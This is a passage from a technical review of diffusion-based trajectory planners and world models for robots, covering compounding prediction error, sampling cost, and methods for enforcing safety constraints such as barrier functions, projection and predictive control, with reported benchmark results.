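5. Return to step 2 until no noise remains.
6. Execute the first action of the plan and return to step 1.

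To plan a route to a goal, the user also overwrites the last state with the goal after every denoising step. The model then fills in the states in between. Chained prediction cannot do this directly, because the first move has to depend on a state at the end of the plan.

Janner and colleagues tested Diffuser in three mazes that gave a reward only at the goal, with plans of up to 384 steps. It averaged 119.5, where 100 is a reference expert's score. The best model-free method scored 47.0. MPPI, a conventional planner that samples and compares action sequences, scored 16.2 even though it used the true simulator. MPPI had no prediction error, so Diffuser's advantage over it came from finding better plans. On nine data sets of simulated walking, hopping and running, Diffuser averaged 77.5, about the same as the strongest earlier methods.

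### Leaving out the actions

Decision Diffuser, introduced in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?* (Ajay, Du and colleagues, 2022), generates only states. A separate inverse model takes two successive planned states and outputs the action that should lead from the first to the second. Ajay and colleagues chose this design because actions are sometimes discrete, and because motor torques change more abruptly than positions and are harder to model. In their tests, it clearly outperformed diffusion over states and actions together.

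Decision Diffuser also replaces the reward gradient. During training, the network receives the trajectory's total reward as a label, which the training procedure sometimes leaves blank. When generating a plan, the user supplies a high target reward and combines two noise estimates:

ε̂ = ε̂(no label) + ω · [ε̂(label) − ε̂(no label)].

A value of ω above 1 exaggerates whatever distinguishes high-reward trajectories from ordinary ones. The label can also indicate a skill or a constraint. As in Diffuser, the controller executes one action, then replans from the observed state.

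### The Trajectory Transformer still chains its predictions

The Trajectory Transformer also models states, actions and rewards together, but it generates them one number at a time. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) divides each variable's range into numbered intervals and represents each value by the number of its interval, called a token. The model predicts each token from those before it. For a robot with four state variables and two motor commands, each time step has seven tokens including the reward, so a 50-step plan has 350.

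The model trains by teacher forcing, so it has the same mismatch between training and use as a recurrent model. It plans by beam search, which extends several candidate sequences at once and keeps those with the highest predicted reward, including an estimate of reward beyond the plan. The model also samples the actions, so they tend to resemble recorded ones, which makes it harder for the search to exploit the model's errors in unfamiliar regions.

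Although the transformer also feeds its own predictions back in as input, its 100-step rollout looked like a real trajectory, while a one-step model's became physically implausible. The transformer had the recent history as context and could represent several distinct outcomes, whereas the one-step model predicted a single bell curve from the latest state. Both models trained on data from one policy, so the comparison does not show how they would handle unfamiliar actions. The transformer also divides continuous values into intervals, which limits its precision. If 100 equal intervals cover a ten-metre room, it cannot locate the border of a forbidden zone more finely than ten centimetres.

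### Choosing actions and predicting their consequences

Diffuser, Decision Diffuser and the Trajectory Transformer are planners, whereas a trajectory-level world model predicts what will happen under actions or a policy that the user supplies. This difference matters for safety because a method for generating successful plans can also generate outcomes that depend on luck.

Guidance can alter the predicted physics as well as the choice of action. Suppose the robot slips in half of its recorded crossings of an icy patch, and a crossing earns a reward of 1 without a slip and 0 with one. A perfect model guided by exp(J) gives the successful crossings a weight of e and the others a weight of 1. The robot therefore avoids slipping in e/(e + 1), or 73%, of the generated crossings, although the true share is 50%. With a target reward of 1, a perfect model of the Decision Diffuser type would generate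 no slips.

This problem disappears if the state and the actions fully determine the outcome. *Bayesian Flow Networks for Offline Trajectory Planning* (2026) recounts that Decision Diffuser outperformed Diffuser in deterministic environments but lost this advantage as Ajay and colleagues added randomness. The problem may help explain this result, because the inverse model can choose the action that goes with a lucky next state but cannot ensure that the state occurs.

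Policy-guided trajectory diffusion, or PolyGRAD, is closer to an ordinary dynamics model. It denoises a sequence of states and rewards given a sequence of actions, but the actions under a feedback policy depend on states the model has not yet generated. PolyGRAD therefore alternates between removing some noise from the states and moving each action towards what the policy would do in its state. This lets the robot's braking rule respond to the predicted distance from the zone. A related method, policy-guided diffusion, trains a model on states and actions from a fixed data set and steers the samples towards a chosen policy during denoising.

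PolyGRAD generates experience without regard to its value for training. A guide like Diffuser's adds up the rewards within the generated segment but leaves out everything after it. *Advantage-Guided Diffusion for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Eriksson and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two routes and a three-step segment. Reward guidance favours the first route, which earns more within the segment, even though the second leads to a reward of 10 just after the segment ends.

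The remedy uses the advantage A(s, a), which is the value of taking action a in state s minus the value of the state itself. The advantage accounts for later rewards, and in the example it is −7 for the first route and 0 for the second. One version of the guide pushes samples along the gradient of the summed advantages. A more conservative version multiplies the gradient at each step by 1/(1 + e^A), which weakens the push where the estimated advantage is already high and so limits the harm from overestimates.

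Foffano and colleagues prove that the guided trajectories come from a policy at least as good as the original, but with extra weights that depend on the states visited. Those weights can change how often random outcomes appear, as in the ice example, so the data may be good for training a policy but unsuitable for estimating the chance of an accident.

The two guides were tested inside PolyGRAD on four simulated tasks. On the half-cheetah, they reached returns of 4,865 and 4,642, compared with 4,188 for reward guidance and 3,879 for PolyGRAD alone. On the one-legged hopper, both did slightly worse than PolyGRAD. The other baselines used no model, so the comparison included no chained model, and prediction error was not measured. These results therefore cannot test the paper's claim that joint generation drastically reduces compounding error.

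### Diffusion World Model

*Diffusion World Model* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison. Its model takes the current state, the next action and a target reward, but not the later actions, and generates the following states and rewards together. A learning algorithm adds up the generated rewards over H steps, adds the estimated value of the final state, and uses the total to train a policy.

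They measured the prediction error of five models on one task, a simulated two-legged walker, using 100 recorded sequences per model from the data set the models trained on. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted state.

| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chained one-step model | 0.036 | 0.158 | 0.350 | 0.617 | 0.919 | 1.239 | 1.489 |
| Diffusion World Model | 0.105 | 0.417 | 0.453 | 0.480 | 0.485 | 0.535 | 0.515 |

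The diffusion model was less accurate than the one-step model up to three steps ahead and more accurate from the fourth. At seven steps its error was 65% lower, even though it received only the first recorded action and the one-step model received all of them. However, the standard deviations were often about as large as the averages. The recordings also came from just two fixed policies, one half-trained and one expert, so the diffusion model could guess the missing actions well from typical behaviour. It could not do this for a planner that tests unusual actions.

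The researchers then varied how far ahead the learning algorithm looked, using diffusion models trained on 32-step sequences. The table shows their reported returns, averaged over nine tasks, on a scale where 1 is expert performance. TD3+BC and IQL are standard algorithms for learning from recorded data.

| Simulation horizon | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion with TD3+BC | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
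| Diffusion with IQL | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

As the horizon grew, returns rose at first and then stayed about level. With the one-step model, they usually peaked at a horizon of one or two steps and had clearly fallen by five steps, the longest horizon Ding and colleagues tried.

The headline result is a 44% gain in return over one-step models, from 0.446 to 0.643. It averages three learning algorithms, for which the gains differ widely:

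| Learning algorithm | One-step model | Diffusion World Model | No model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 0.368 | 0.679 | 0.693 |
| IQL | 0.432 | 0.641 | 0.601 |
| Q-learning with an uncertainty penalty | 0.537 | 0.610 | – |

The comparison changes the source of the actions as well as the prediction method. The one-step model simulated the policy under training, which could drift towards actions missing from the data and exploit the model's errors there. The diffusion model's trajectories followed the behaviour in the data regardless of the current policy, which Ding and colleagues describe as a form of regularisation. The gain was 85% with TD3+BC but only 14% with the algorithm that penalises uncertain predictions, which suggests that much of the benefit came from preventing exploitation. They also tuned the diffusion model's target reward for each task, a setting the one-step model does not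 have.

With TD3+BC, the diffusion model did no better than learning without a model (last column), so its gain came mainly from avoiding the damage that the one-step model caused. Replacing the diffusion model with a transformer lowered the return to 0.442 with TD3+BC and 0.519 with IQL. That transformer received only the first action, so this was not a test of the Trajectory Transformer, which generates its own actions.

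### Does joint generation remove compounding error?

In a chained rollout, each state depends only on earlier ones, so later states cannot correct an early mistake. Joint generation adjusts all the states together, and its training loss covers the whole trajectory. This can keep the error at distant steps low, as it did for the walker.

It does not improve the worst case. Suppose a plan contains states ŝ(k) and actions a(k), and let δ be the largest inconsistency between neighbouring states:

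‖ŝ(k+1) − f(ŝ(k), a(k))‖ ≤ δ.

If the robot executes these actions without replanning, let e(k) be its distance from the plan. The error recursion for a chained rollout then becomes

e(k+1) ≤ L·e(k) + δ,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the real system and δ replaces the one-step error. If L = 1 and every planned step is one centimetre too long, the robot will be half a metre behind its plan after fifty steps. Inconsistencies in different directions may cancel, but the denoising process does not guarantee it.

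Measured error also grows with the horizon. Ding and colleagues trained models on sequences of 8 and 32 steps and averaged the error over each sequence and all nine tasks. With the same number of denoising steps, the average error was 0.87 for the 8-step sequences and 5.07 for the 32-step sequences. Ding and colleagues suggest that later states are harder to predict by any method because recordings start in similar states and then diverge.

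The Diffuser paper states that Diffuser does not suffer from the compounding errors of one-step models. Yet when Janner and colleagues used it as a dynamics model inside conventional planners such as MPPI, it performed no better than random. They concluded that Diffuser succeeds because it combines modelling with planning, not because it predicts more accurately. The failure does not prove that errors compounded, since MPPI tries action sequences that are rare in the data and Diffuser had learned to generate familiar ones. But the result does mean that good plans are not evidence of accurate prediction under arbitrary actions.

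### Impossible steps and stitched plans

The denoising network learns the dynamics only as a pattern in the data, so a finished plan can contain a step that the robot cannot make. Decision Diffuser, like a direct model, might plan a jump over the forbidden zone between 1.00 and 1.10 metres, from 0.98 metres to 1.12 in one step. The inverse model has to output some action, so it may output full speed, which will move the robot to 1.00 metres and into the zone.

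Strong guidance makes such jumps more likely, because it can push a trajectory away from the training data faster than the denoising network can restore its consistency. A safety constraint that moves individual states out of the unsafe zone can have the same effect. Janner and colleagues set the guidance strength α to 0.1 on most tasks but had to reduce it to 0.0001 on one hopper data set.

An engineer can check a plan for impossible steps by using a separate one-step model to predict the next state from each planned state and action, then comparing each prediction with the next state in the plan. Each prediction starts from a planned state, so the model's errors do not accumulate across checks. If the plan contains only states, the inverse model has to supply the actions first. *Compositional Visual Planning via Inference-Time Diffusion Scaling* (2026) also cites methods designed to detect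 infeasible diffusion plans automatically.

Plans are also largely limited to behaviour in the recordings. Diffuser multiplies the data distribution by exp(J), so a trajectory with zero probability under that distribution still has zero probability afterwards, however high its reward. If no recording contains an emergency stop, the planner is unlikely to generate one. This also keeps the planner away from many regions where its predictions would be unreliable.

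Stitching together segments of different paths relaxes this limit. Janner and colleagues trained Diffuser only on straight paths, and it generated V-shaped ones by joining two straight segments where they crossed. Only the individual segments resembled the training data. But a robot with momentum may have different velocities on two paths where they cross, so the paths may not share a state there. If the model joins them anyway, the plan contains a turn that the robot cannot make.

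### Chaining segments and Diffusion Forcing

A model that generates a fixed number of steps can cover a longer horizon by starting each new segment from the last state of the previous one. Errors then compound from one segment to the next, as they do between the windows of an any-step model. A controller that replans avoids this by starting each plan from an observed state, but it still cannot predict what happens beyond the end of the segment.

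Errors also compound when video models generate long videos in pieces, which is the situation Self Forcing trains for. Ding's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning*, which includes Diffusion World Model, also studies video world models that generate frame by frame or in chunks. It treats compounding error as a separate measure of their performance.

Diffusion Forcing (2024) combines chained and joint generation. Ordinary trajectory diffusion gives every time step the same noise level. Next-step prediction is equivalent to giving past steps no noise and the next step, which is entirely unknown, the maximum noise level. During training, Diffusion Forcing draws a separate random noise level for each time step and gives the network all the levels, so a single network learns both tasks and the cases between them.

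During generation, the user can keep near-future steps less noisy than distant ones, so the first few steps are settled while later ones can still change. Once a step is fully denoised, it joins the history, and the window moves forward to include a new step of pure noise.

Giving each step its own noise level also helps with faulty predictions. The user can label a generated state as slightly noisy even though it looks clean, so the network relies on it less than on a recorded state. This resembles adding noise to the inputs of a one-step model, except that the network also receives the noise level and can treat a recorded state as exact. The method still passes predicted states forward as the window moves, so it can slow the growth of error but cannot prevent it. The network also has more to learn, since ten noise levels over 50 steps allow 10^50 combinations.

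### Sampling cost

A diffusion model that generates a whole trajectory at once runs its network once per denoising step, regardless of the trajectory's length. Ding and colleagues' Diffusion World Model used three denoising steps and generated 128 trajectories in 0.031 seconds for any horizon up to seven time steps. A one-step diffusion model of the same size needed 0.198 seconds for seven time steps because it repeated the denoising for each one. An ordinary one-step network needs no denoising and is much faster. Training a policy for a fixed number of updates took about 18,000 seconds with Diffusion World Model and 2,300 with the ordinary network.

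For a robot that acts 50 times a second, 0.031 seconds is already longer than the 0.020 seconds between actions. Diffusion World Model avoids this delay by generating trajectories only while it trains a policy. Decision Diffuser has to generate a plan before every action. In Ding and colleagues' tests, it took 7.5 seconds of computation, compared with 1.6 seconds for their trained policy, and achieved almost the same return.

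Using fewer denoising steps saves time but can reduce accuracy. In Diffusion World Model, going from three steps to one raised the average prediction error from 0.87 to 2.8. Diffuser can use fewer steps by adding a little noise to its previous plan and then removing it. On the walker task, this cut the number of steps to a tenth with only a small loss in performance. The shortcut works best when the situation has changed little since the last plan, and less well when an obstacle suddenly appears.

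Foffano and colleagues still name generation time as the main limitation of their 2026 method, and suggest reducing it with flow matching or by generating in a compressed latent space.

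## Enforcing safety constraints on generated trajectories

A diffusion planner can generate an unsafe plan even if it models its training data accurately. The training trajectories may cross a forbidden zone, or the zone may have been added after they were recorded. Retraining for every new constraint is slow, so most methods change the denoising process of a planner that is already trained. Nearly all their guarantees apply to the planned trajectory, so the robot can still violate a constraint if it deviates from the plan.

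The methods need a function b(s) that is non-negative on safe states. For the wheeled robot, b can be the clearance, which is the distance to the edge of the zone, counted as negative inside the zone.

### Guidance by a cost gradient

The weakest method is Diffuser's guidance with a safety score in place of the reward. Each denoising step shifts the mean μ of the next trajectory to

μ + λ·∇B(μ),

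where B is the safety score for the whole trajectory, such as its smallest clearance, and λ sets the strength of the push.

*D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş and colleagues, 2026) derives its guidance by weighting each trajectory by exp(B/T), where T is a "temperature". The weights make unsafe plans rarer but do not rule them out. Suppose a planner generates two routes equally often, one that clears the unsafe zone by 10 centimetres (B = 0.10 metres) and one that enters it by 5 (B = −0.05 metres). After weighting, the share of unsafe plans is 1/(1 + e^(0.15/T)), with T in metres, which is 18% for T = 0.1 and 5% for T = 0.05. Lowering T further reduces the share but strengthens the guidance, which makes impossible steps more likely.

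Guidance also needs a penalty that changes smoothly, because a penalty of 1 inside the zone and 0 outside has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Even with a smooth penalty, the push away from an obstacle may cancel the push towards the goal. Sayar and colleagues reduce this problem by increasing the safety weight as the robot approaches an obstacle.

In tests on a simulated robot arm with fixed obstacles, the guidance method CoBL-Diffusion reached the goal without a collision in all 20 runs, but it satisfied every safety constraint in only 5% of them. The constraints included staying inside a permitted area, which probably explains most of the failures.

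### Conditioning on a cost budget

A second approach gives the constraint to the network as an input. It works like Decision Diffuser, except that the label is the trajectory's total cost and the user supplies a cost limit instead of a target reward. The update rule is the same, and ω still sets how strongly the label affects the plan.

TREBI (2023) plans for budgets that can change at run time. As the robot incurs costs, the planner has to subtract them from the budget before making the next plan.

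With ω = 1, a perfect model generates plans that are distributed like the recorded trajectories with that label. This does not guarantee that the robot will stay within the budget. In the earlier icy patch example, a budget of zero would select crossings without a slip, but the robot would still slip half the time. The label is also unreliable for budgets that rarely occur in the recordings.

In *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control*, Zhang, Papachristodoulou and colleagues (2025) tested a planner conditioned on the constraint itself, so their results are only indirect evidence about budgets. In two mazes with added obstacles, conditioning reduced the total violation in the generated plans from 7.3 to 1.1 and from 12.4 to 1.7. It had little effect on a simulated swimming robot with a speed limit on one joint, where the violation fell from 8.4 to 8.0 in the plans and from 1.1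 to 1.0 during execution.

### Lagrangian methods

Guidance requires the user to choose λ in advance, while a Lagrangian method adjusts it during denoising. Let g(x) measure how far a draft trajectory x violates the constraint, with negative values for drafts that satisfy it. Each denoising step then has two parts:

1. Take an ordinary denoising step and subtract (β/2)·λ·∇g(x), where β is the size of the step.
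2. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η·g(x)), where η is a fixed rate.

In the primal-dual method, the push toward satisfying the constraint grows while the draft trajectory violates it and weakens once the violation ends. The augmented Lagrangian method uses max(0, λ + ρ·g(x)) as the weight when updating both the trajectory x and the multiplier λ, where a positive g(x) means that x violates the constraint. It also increases ρ at every step, so the push responds immediately to a large violation.

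Zhang and colleagues prove that the primal-dual method converges to a local optimum as the number of denoising steps goes to infinity, but a real planner stops much earlier. The constraint in the proof also applies to the average of g over many plans, so it can hold even when some plans enter the zone. For example, it holds if two thirds of the plans clear the zone by 10 centimetres and one third enter it by 20, because the average is then zero.

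Averaging only the positive values of g would close this loophole, but that function has a kink at zero. Where the method needs a smooth function, the paper uses g/(1 + e^(−g)), which is slightly negative for safe plans, so they can still offset unsafe ones. The average could be zero even with about 27% of the plans violating the constraint by one unit.

The remaining violations were small in practice. Plans from the augmented method had a total violation of 0.002 in one maze and 0.033 in the other, compared with 0.013 and 0.069 for the primal-dual method.

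### Projection onto the safe set

Projection replaces every draft with the nearest safe trajectory:

next draft = the trajectory x in the safe set that minimises ‖x − y‖²,

where y is the result of an ordinary denoising step. Every draft then satisfies the constraint, including the final one. In both mazes, the violation in the plans was zero.

A projected plan is only as good as the definition of the safe set. Suppose a forbidden zone covers the robot's path from 1.00 to 1.10 metres, and a draft plan has successive positions of 1.02, 1.04, 1.06 and 1.08 metres. Projection moves the first two back to the near edge and the last two forward to the far edge. The plan now jumps 10 centimetres in one step, but the robot moves only 2 centimetres per step. Later denoising steps may smooth out the jump, but a jump created by the last projection remains because no denoising follows it.

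Projected plans also tend to lie on the boundary of the safe set, which leaves no room for error when the robot carries them out. This happens because the nearest safe point to an unsafe one is always on the boundary. When Zhang and colleagues sampled points that had to stay outside a circle, most of the projected samples lay on the circle, while samples from the two Lagrangian methods were more spread out.

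### Barrier conditions inside denoising

SafeDiffuser, which Xiao, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, moves unsafe waypoints out of the zone gradually. It adapts the control barrier function, which control engineers use to limit how fast a system may approach the edge of its safe set. Let u be the rate at which denoising changes a waypoint x. At each denoising step, a barrier method picks the u closest to the model's own choice that satisfies

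∇b(x)·u + κ·sgn(b)·|b|^ρ ≥ 0, with 0 < ρ < 1.

For a safe waypoint, the condition limits how fast the clearance can shrink and stops it at zero. For an unsafe one, it forces the violation to shrink. If ρ were 1, the violation would decay exponentially and never quite reach zero. With ρ below 1, it reaches zero after a time of at most

|b|^(1−ρ) / (κ(1−ρ)),

as Zhang, Li and da Silva (2026), in *Latent Barrier Steering*, explain. For a waypoint 25 centimetres inside the zone, with ρ = 1/2 and κ = 2, the limit is 0.5. If the whole denoising process has length 1, the waypoint is out of the zone by the halfway point.

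SafeDiffuser guarantees that the finished plan lies in the safe set. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues measured no violations in its maze plans. The main difficulty is the "local trap", where a waypoint reaches the edge of an obstacle and the model keeps pushing it in a direction that the barrier blocks. SafeDiffuser has three variants with different schedules for the barrier values. Two of the variants relax the barrier condition or change it during denoising.

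### Safe drafts and safe motion

Ku and Lyu (2026), in *PC-Diffuser*, object that SafeDiffuser applies the barrier condition to the wrong sequence. The condition links one draft of the plan to the next, but safety depends on the states the robot reaches one after another. Suppose the robot approaches the zone at full speed and the plan tells it to stop just short of the edge:

- Planned position at step 50, in the last three drafts: 1.04 → 1.01 → 0.98 metres.
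- Actual position at steps 49, 50 and 51: 0.98 → 1.00 → 1.01 metres.

The draft trajectories move out of the unsafe zone, as the barrier condition requires, but the robot still enters it because the plan includes a stop too abrupt for the robot to make.

A barrier condition can also apply along the motion:

b(s(k+1)) ≥ (1 − κ)·b(s(k)), with κ between 0 and 1.

With κ = 0.1, a robot 20 centimetres from the zone may come at most 2 centimetres closer in the next step, and one 10 centimetres away may come at most 1 centimetre closer. The robot therefore has to slow down before it reaches the edge. Zhang and colleagues impose this condition on successive planned states and use an inverse model to find the action that leads from each state to the next. They assume that such a model exists and that actions have no limits, but real motors do have limits.

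Even small errors in reaching the planned states weaken the guarantee. Suppose the robot replans at every step and its actual clearance is at most e below the planned value. If it starts in the safe set, its clearance stays above −e/κ. With e = 1 millimetre and κ = 0.1, the robot could end up a centimetre inside the zone even though every plan satisfied the condition.

Zhang and colleagues measured constraint violations separately in plans and during execution. The constraints were speed limits on one joint each of a simulated hopping robot and a simulated swimming robot. The table shows the average total violation over ten random environments.

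| Method | Hopper, planned | Hopper, executed | Swimmer, planned | Swimmer, executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 2.55 | 2.61 | 8.38 | 1.12 |
| Conditioning | 1.06 | 1.38 | 8.02 | 1.00 |
| Primal-dual | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Projection | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| SafeDiffuser | 0.00 | – | 0.00 | – |

Planned and executed totals may cover different numbers of steps, so comparing methods within a column is safer. On the swimmer, projection produced plans with no violations, but its executed violation was more than half that of the unconstrained planner. The augmented Lagrangian method left small violations in its plans but almost none in execution. A likely reason is that projected plans lie exactly at the speed limit, so any error in execution breaks it. Projection does not always do worse in execution, since it had the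 lowest total in both columns on the hopper. The paper has no execution results for SafeDiffuser because it treats SafeDiffuser as a method for planning only.

The differences were larger when a rolling ball had to avoid an obstacle whose motion the planner could not predict. The planner updated the constraint from the obstacle's current position. During execution, the violation rate was 38% for Diffuser, 33% with conditioning, 26% with projection and about 2% with either Lagrangian method.

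### A predictive controller inside the loop

Projection can take the robot's dynamics into account if the safe set contains only trajectories that the robot can follow. D-SafeMPC does this with model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises a short sequence of actions using an explicit model of the system. Each denoising step proceeds as follows:

1. Take an ordinary step, guided away from obstacles and towards the goal, to get a draft y.
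2. In the second half of denoising, find the trajectory τ that minimises (τ − y)ᵀQ(τ − y), subject to b(s(k)) ≥ 0 and s(k+1) = F(s(k), a(k)) at every time step.
3. Use τ as the input to the next denoising step.

Q weights the parts of the trajectory, and F is the model of the robot. The first half of denoising skips the second line because the trajectories are still mostly noise. The condition on F rules out impossible jumps, such as the one across the forbidden zone.

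If the solver finds a solution after the last denoising step, the plan is safe at every planned time step and feasible under F. The solver can fail when it starts from a poor draft, and guidance makes this less likely. The guarantee holds during execution only if F is accurate. For moving obstacles, D-SafeMPC also assumes that the planner knows their future positions.

Sayar and colleagues tested D-SafeMPC and competing methods on a simulated robot arm, running each method 20 times per scene. The table shows the percentage of runs that reached the goal and satisfied every constraint during execution. Like D-SafeMPC, DPCC-C places a predictive controller in the denoising loop, but it lacks the barrier guidance.

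| Planner | Fixed obstacles | Moving, scene 1 | Moving, scene 2 | Moving, scene 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 5 | 20 | 17.5 | 32.5 |
| CoBL-Diffusion (guidance) | 5 | 10 | 77.5 | 80 |
| DPCC-C | 90 | 75 | 45 | 42.5 |
| D-SafeMPC | 80 | 100 | 87.5 | 92.5 |

D-SafeMPC had the highest rate in all three scenes with moving obstacles. It did slightly worse than DPCC-C with fixed obstacles, but 20 runs are too few to treat that difference as reliable. In every scene, all of D-SafeMPC's successful runs also satisfied the safety constraints, so the runs that failed were those that did not reach the goal without a collision.

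The team also ran the planner on a physical arm but reported no success rates. They set the arm's dynamics to 5% of their normal scale to keep controller errors small. Moving slowly is a simple way to keep the arm closer to its planned trajectory, but many tasks do not allow it.

### PC-Diffuser

Ku and Lyu argue that a safety method should check the motion that a vehicle will carry out, use realistic dynamics and change the plan as little as possible. Their method, PC-Diffuser, is designed for cars. At each denoising step, it estimates the clean trajectory and simulates a car that follows it:

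1. A tracking controller computes the steering and acceleration needed to follow the draft.
2. The filter keeps the steering and finds the speed v closest to the controller's choice that satisfies c·v ≥ −κ·b, where c is the change in clearance per metre driven.
3. A simple model of the car's motion advances the simulation by one time step, and the procedure returns to the first line until the end of the plan.

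PC-Diffuser then adds noise to the simulated trajectory and continues denoising from there. Suppose a car drives straight at a parked one 10 metres away, so that c = −1. With κ = 0.5 per second, it may travel at no more than 5 metres per second. The car slows down but stays on its planned path, whereas a filter that can also change the steering might make it swerve into another lane.

Ku and Lyu prove that a permitted speed always exists, because stopping satisfies the condition. But their formula for the change in clearance includes only the car's own motion, so it ignores the possibility that another car hits the stopped one. The proof also assumes the car can stop instantly, which real brakes cannot do. In practice, the filter has slack variables that allow it to violate the condition when necessary.

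The main test used nuPlan, a driving simulator built from recorded traffic. Each method was run on 68 scenarios selected because the original diffusion planner had collided in them. The collision rates below are from execution in the simulator.

| Method | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Original planner | 100% (by selection) |
| Guidance | 74% |
| SafeDiffuser, three variants | 79–89% |
| Predictive control with a barrier | 79% |
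| PC-Diffuser | 10% |

SafeDiffuser's high collision rate illustrates that a safe plan does not guarantee safe driving. Some collisions may instead have come from wrong predictions of what other cars would do, since the plan also depends on those. Ku and Lyu ran all the methods themselves, but the baseline percentages match a set of 70 scenarios rather than 68, so the baselines may have been tested on a slightly different set. Choosing scenarios where the original planner had failed also exaggerates the improvement over it, because a planner with some randomness might avoid some of those collisions on a second attempt.

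When PC-Diffuser corrected only the finished plan, its collision rate rose from 10% to 17%. Replacing its tracking controller with a method that ignored the car's dynamics raised the rate to 21%, still far below the baselines. Much of PC-Diffuser's advantage therefore seems to come from slowing down along the planned path. Ku and Lyu attribute most of the remaining collisions to simulated cars that sometimes close in from all sides.

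PC-Diffuser also raised the overall driving score from 0.83 to 0.88 on one standard test set and from 0.69 to 0.78 on another. This score rewards progress and comfort as well as safety, so the method did not avoid collisions simply by keeping the car still.

### Safe plans that miss the goal

A plan that stops at the edge of an obstacle is safe but does not reach its goal. Zhang, Li and da Silva tested three barrier methods on a moving point, a maze and the hand of a robot arm, each with three new obstacle layouts. SafeFlow and SafeFlowMatcher apply barriers to flow matching instead of diffusion. All the figures are for generated plans.

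| Planner | Safe | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0–38% | 50–100% |
| SafeDiffuser | 100% | 0–34% |
| SafeFlow | 100% | 0–38% |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 98–100% | 0–53% |
| Latent Barrier Steering | 100% | 82–100% |

The three barrier methods correct a route the model has already generated. If an obstacle blocks most of that route, moving the waypoints to the nearest safe positions may leave the plan stuck on the wrong side of it. The planner then needs to switch to another route, such as passing the obstacle on the left instead of the right.

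Latent Barrier Steering trains a model with an extra input z, of at most four numbers, so that similar values of z produce similar trajectories. The planner first adjusts z to increase the plan's smallest clearance, then corrects waypoints using a barrier condition to remove the remaining violations. Both steps are necessary. On the third layout in each environment, adjusting z alone gave safe plans in only 10–20% of cases, while correcting waypoints alone reached the goal in 0–53%.

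Generating many plans and keeping the safest did not work as well. Even with 64 candidates, at most 36% of the final plans reached the goal on any of these three layouts. The plan with the greatest clearance often stays far from the obstacle and never gets past it. Latent Barrier Steering needs recordings that contain several routes, and the planner must be trained with the extra input. Its guarantee covers only the planned path, which for the robot arm is the path of the hand, so the rest of the arm could still hit something.

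Corrections can also push plans further from the data than necessary. In the smaller of the two mazes, Zhang, Papachristodoulou and colleagues measured how far each method moved the original plan. SafeDiffuser moved it 43 units, compared with about 10 for projection and both Lagrangian methods. In the larger maze, all four methods moved it between 188 and 200 units.

### Motion between waypoints

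Most of these methods check a plan only at its waypoints. Suppose the wheeled robot moves at one metre per second, its plan has a waypoint every 0.2 seconds, and two consecutive waypoints are at 0.95 and 1.15 metres. Both are safe and the robot can move from one to the other, but on the way it crosses the zone from 1.00 to 1.10 metres.

A formula for the whole motion reveals the problem. Let t run from 0 to 1 between the two waypoints, so the position is 0.95 + 0.20t. The zone has its centre at 1.05 metres and a radius of 0.05, so the robot is outside it when

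(0.20t − 0.10)² − 0.05² = 0.04t² − 0.04t + 0.0075

is non-negative. The value is 0.0075 at both ends but −0.0025 in the middle.

*Continuous-Time Motion Planning and Steering with Global Convergence* (Amiri, Didari and colleagues, 2026) uses a planner called GlobMP, which represents the motion as a polynomial curve and requires each constraint, written as a polynomial, to be non-negative at every instant. GlobMP can also correct a learned plan by keeping the curve within a set distance of the original. A simpler safeguard is to add a margin at the waypoints. A robot with top speed v and waypoints Δ seconds apart is always within v·Δ/2 of a waypoint, so a clearance of 10 centimetres would be enough in this example.

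Amiri and colleagues also had twelve small physical robots exchange places among virtual obstacles, with one run per planner on each map. With GlobMP, no robot entered an obstacle on any of the four maps with obstacles. On the map with three conveyor belts, up to five robots at once were inside an obstacle with DiRecT, a diffusion planner with safety constraints, and all twelve were with Final Projection. However, none of the baselines had produced a collision-free plan for twelve robots on this map in the planning tests, so the overlaps are weak evidence of how much safety a good plan loses in execution.

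The paper's larger simulated benchmark needs careful reading for a similar reason. It counts a baseline as successful if any of 64 sampled plans avoids collisions, but a robot can carry out only one plan. The paper separately reports how often a single returned plan succeeds, which is closer to how a robot would perform.

### Computing time

Stronger constraints usually take longer to enforce. The table gives Zhang, Papachristodoulou and colleagues' times for one denoising step, in milliseconds.

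| Method | Small maze | Large maze | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Primal-dual | 1.7 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Projection | 10.7 | 8.3 | 930.5 |
| SafeDiffuser | 120.8 | 221.9 | 930.7 |

The Lagrangian methods add little computation time because they need only the gradient of the constraint. Projection and SafeDiffuser solve an optimisation problem at every denoising step. The time projection takes depends on the constraint. For the rolling ball, a formula gave the nearest safe plan directly, and projection took less than three times as long as Diffuser.

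PC-Diffuser took five times as long as the original planner and produced about two plans a second. Correcting only the finished plan took 1.5 times as long as the original planner, but led to more collisions. Latent Barrier Steering adjusted z once, before the motion began, which took between 0.35 and 4.5 seconds. A robot that acts 50 times a second could not replan before every action with PC-Diffuser or Latent Barrier Steering, so it would need a faster controller to follow the latest plan and react to changes between plans.

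## Turning multi-step error into safety margins

To keep the robot safe, the planner must allow for the gap between predicted and real motion. Control engineers do this by constraint tightening. They bound the prediction error at each future step and shrink the permitted region by that amount, so smaller bounds leave the planner more room.

### Shrinking the permitted region

Suppose the wheeled robot drives along a corridor and must keep its sideways position y between −1 and 1 metre. Let τ(h) be an upper limit on the prediction error h steps ahead. The planner accepts only plans with

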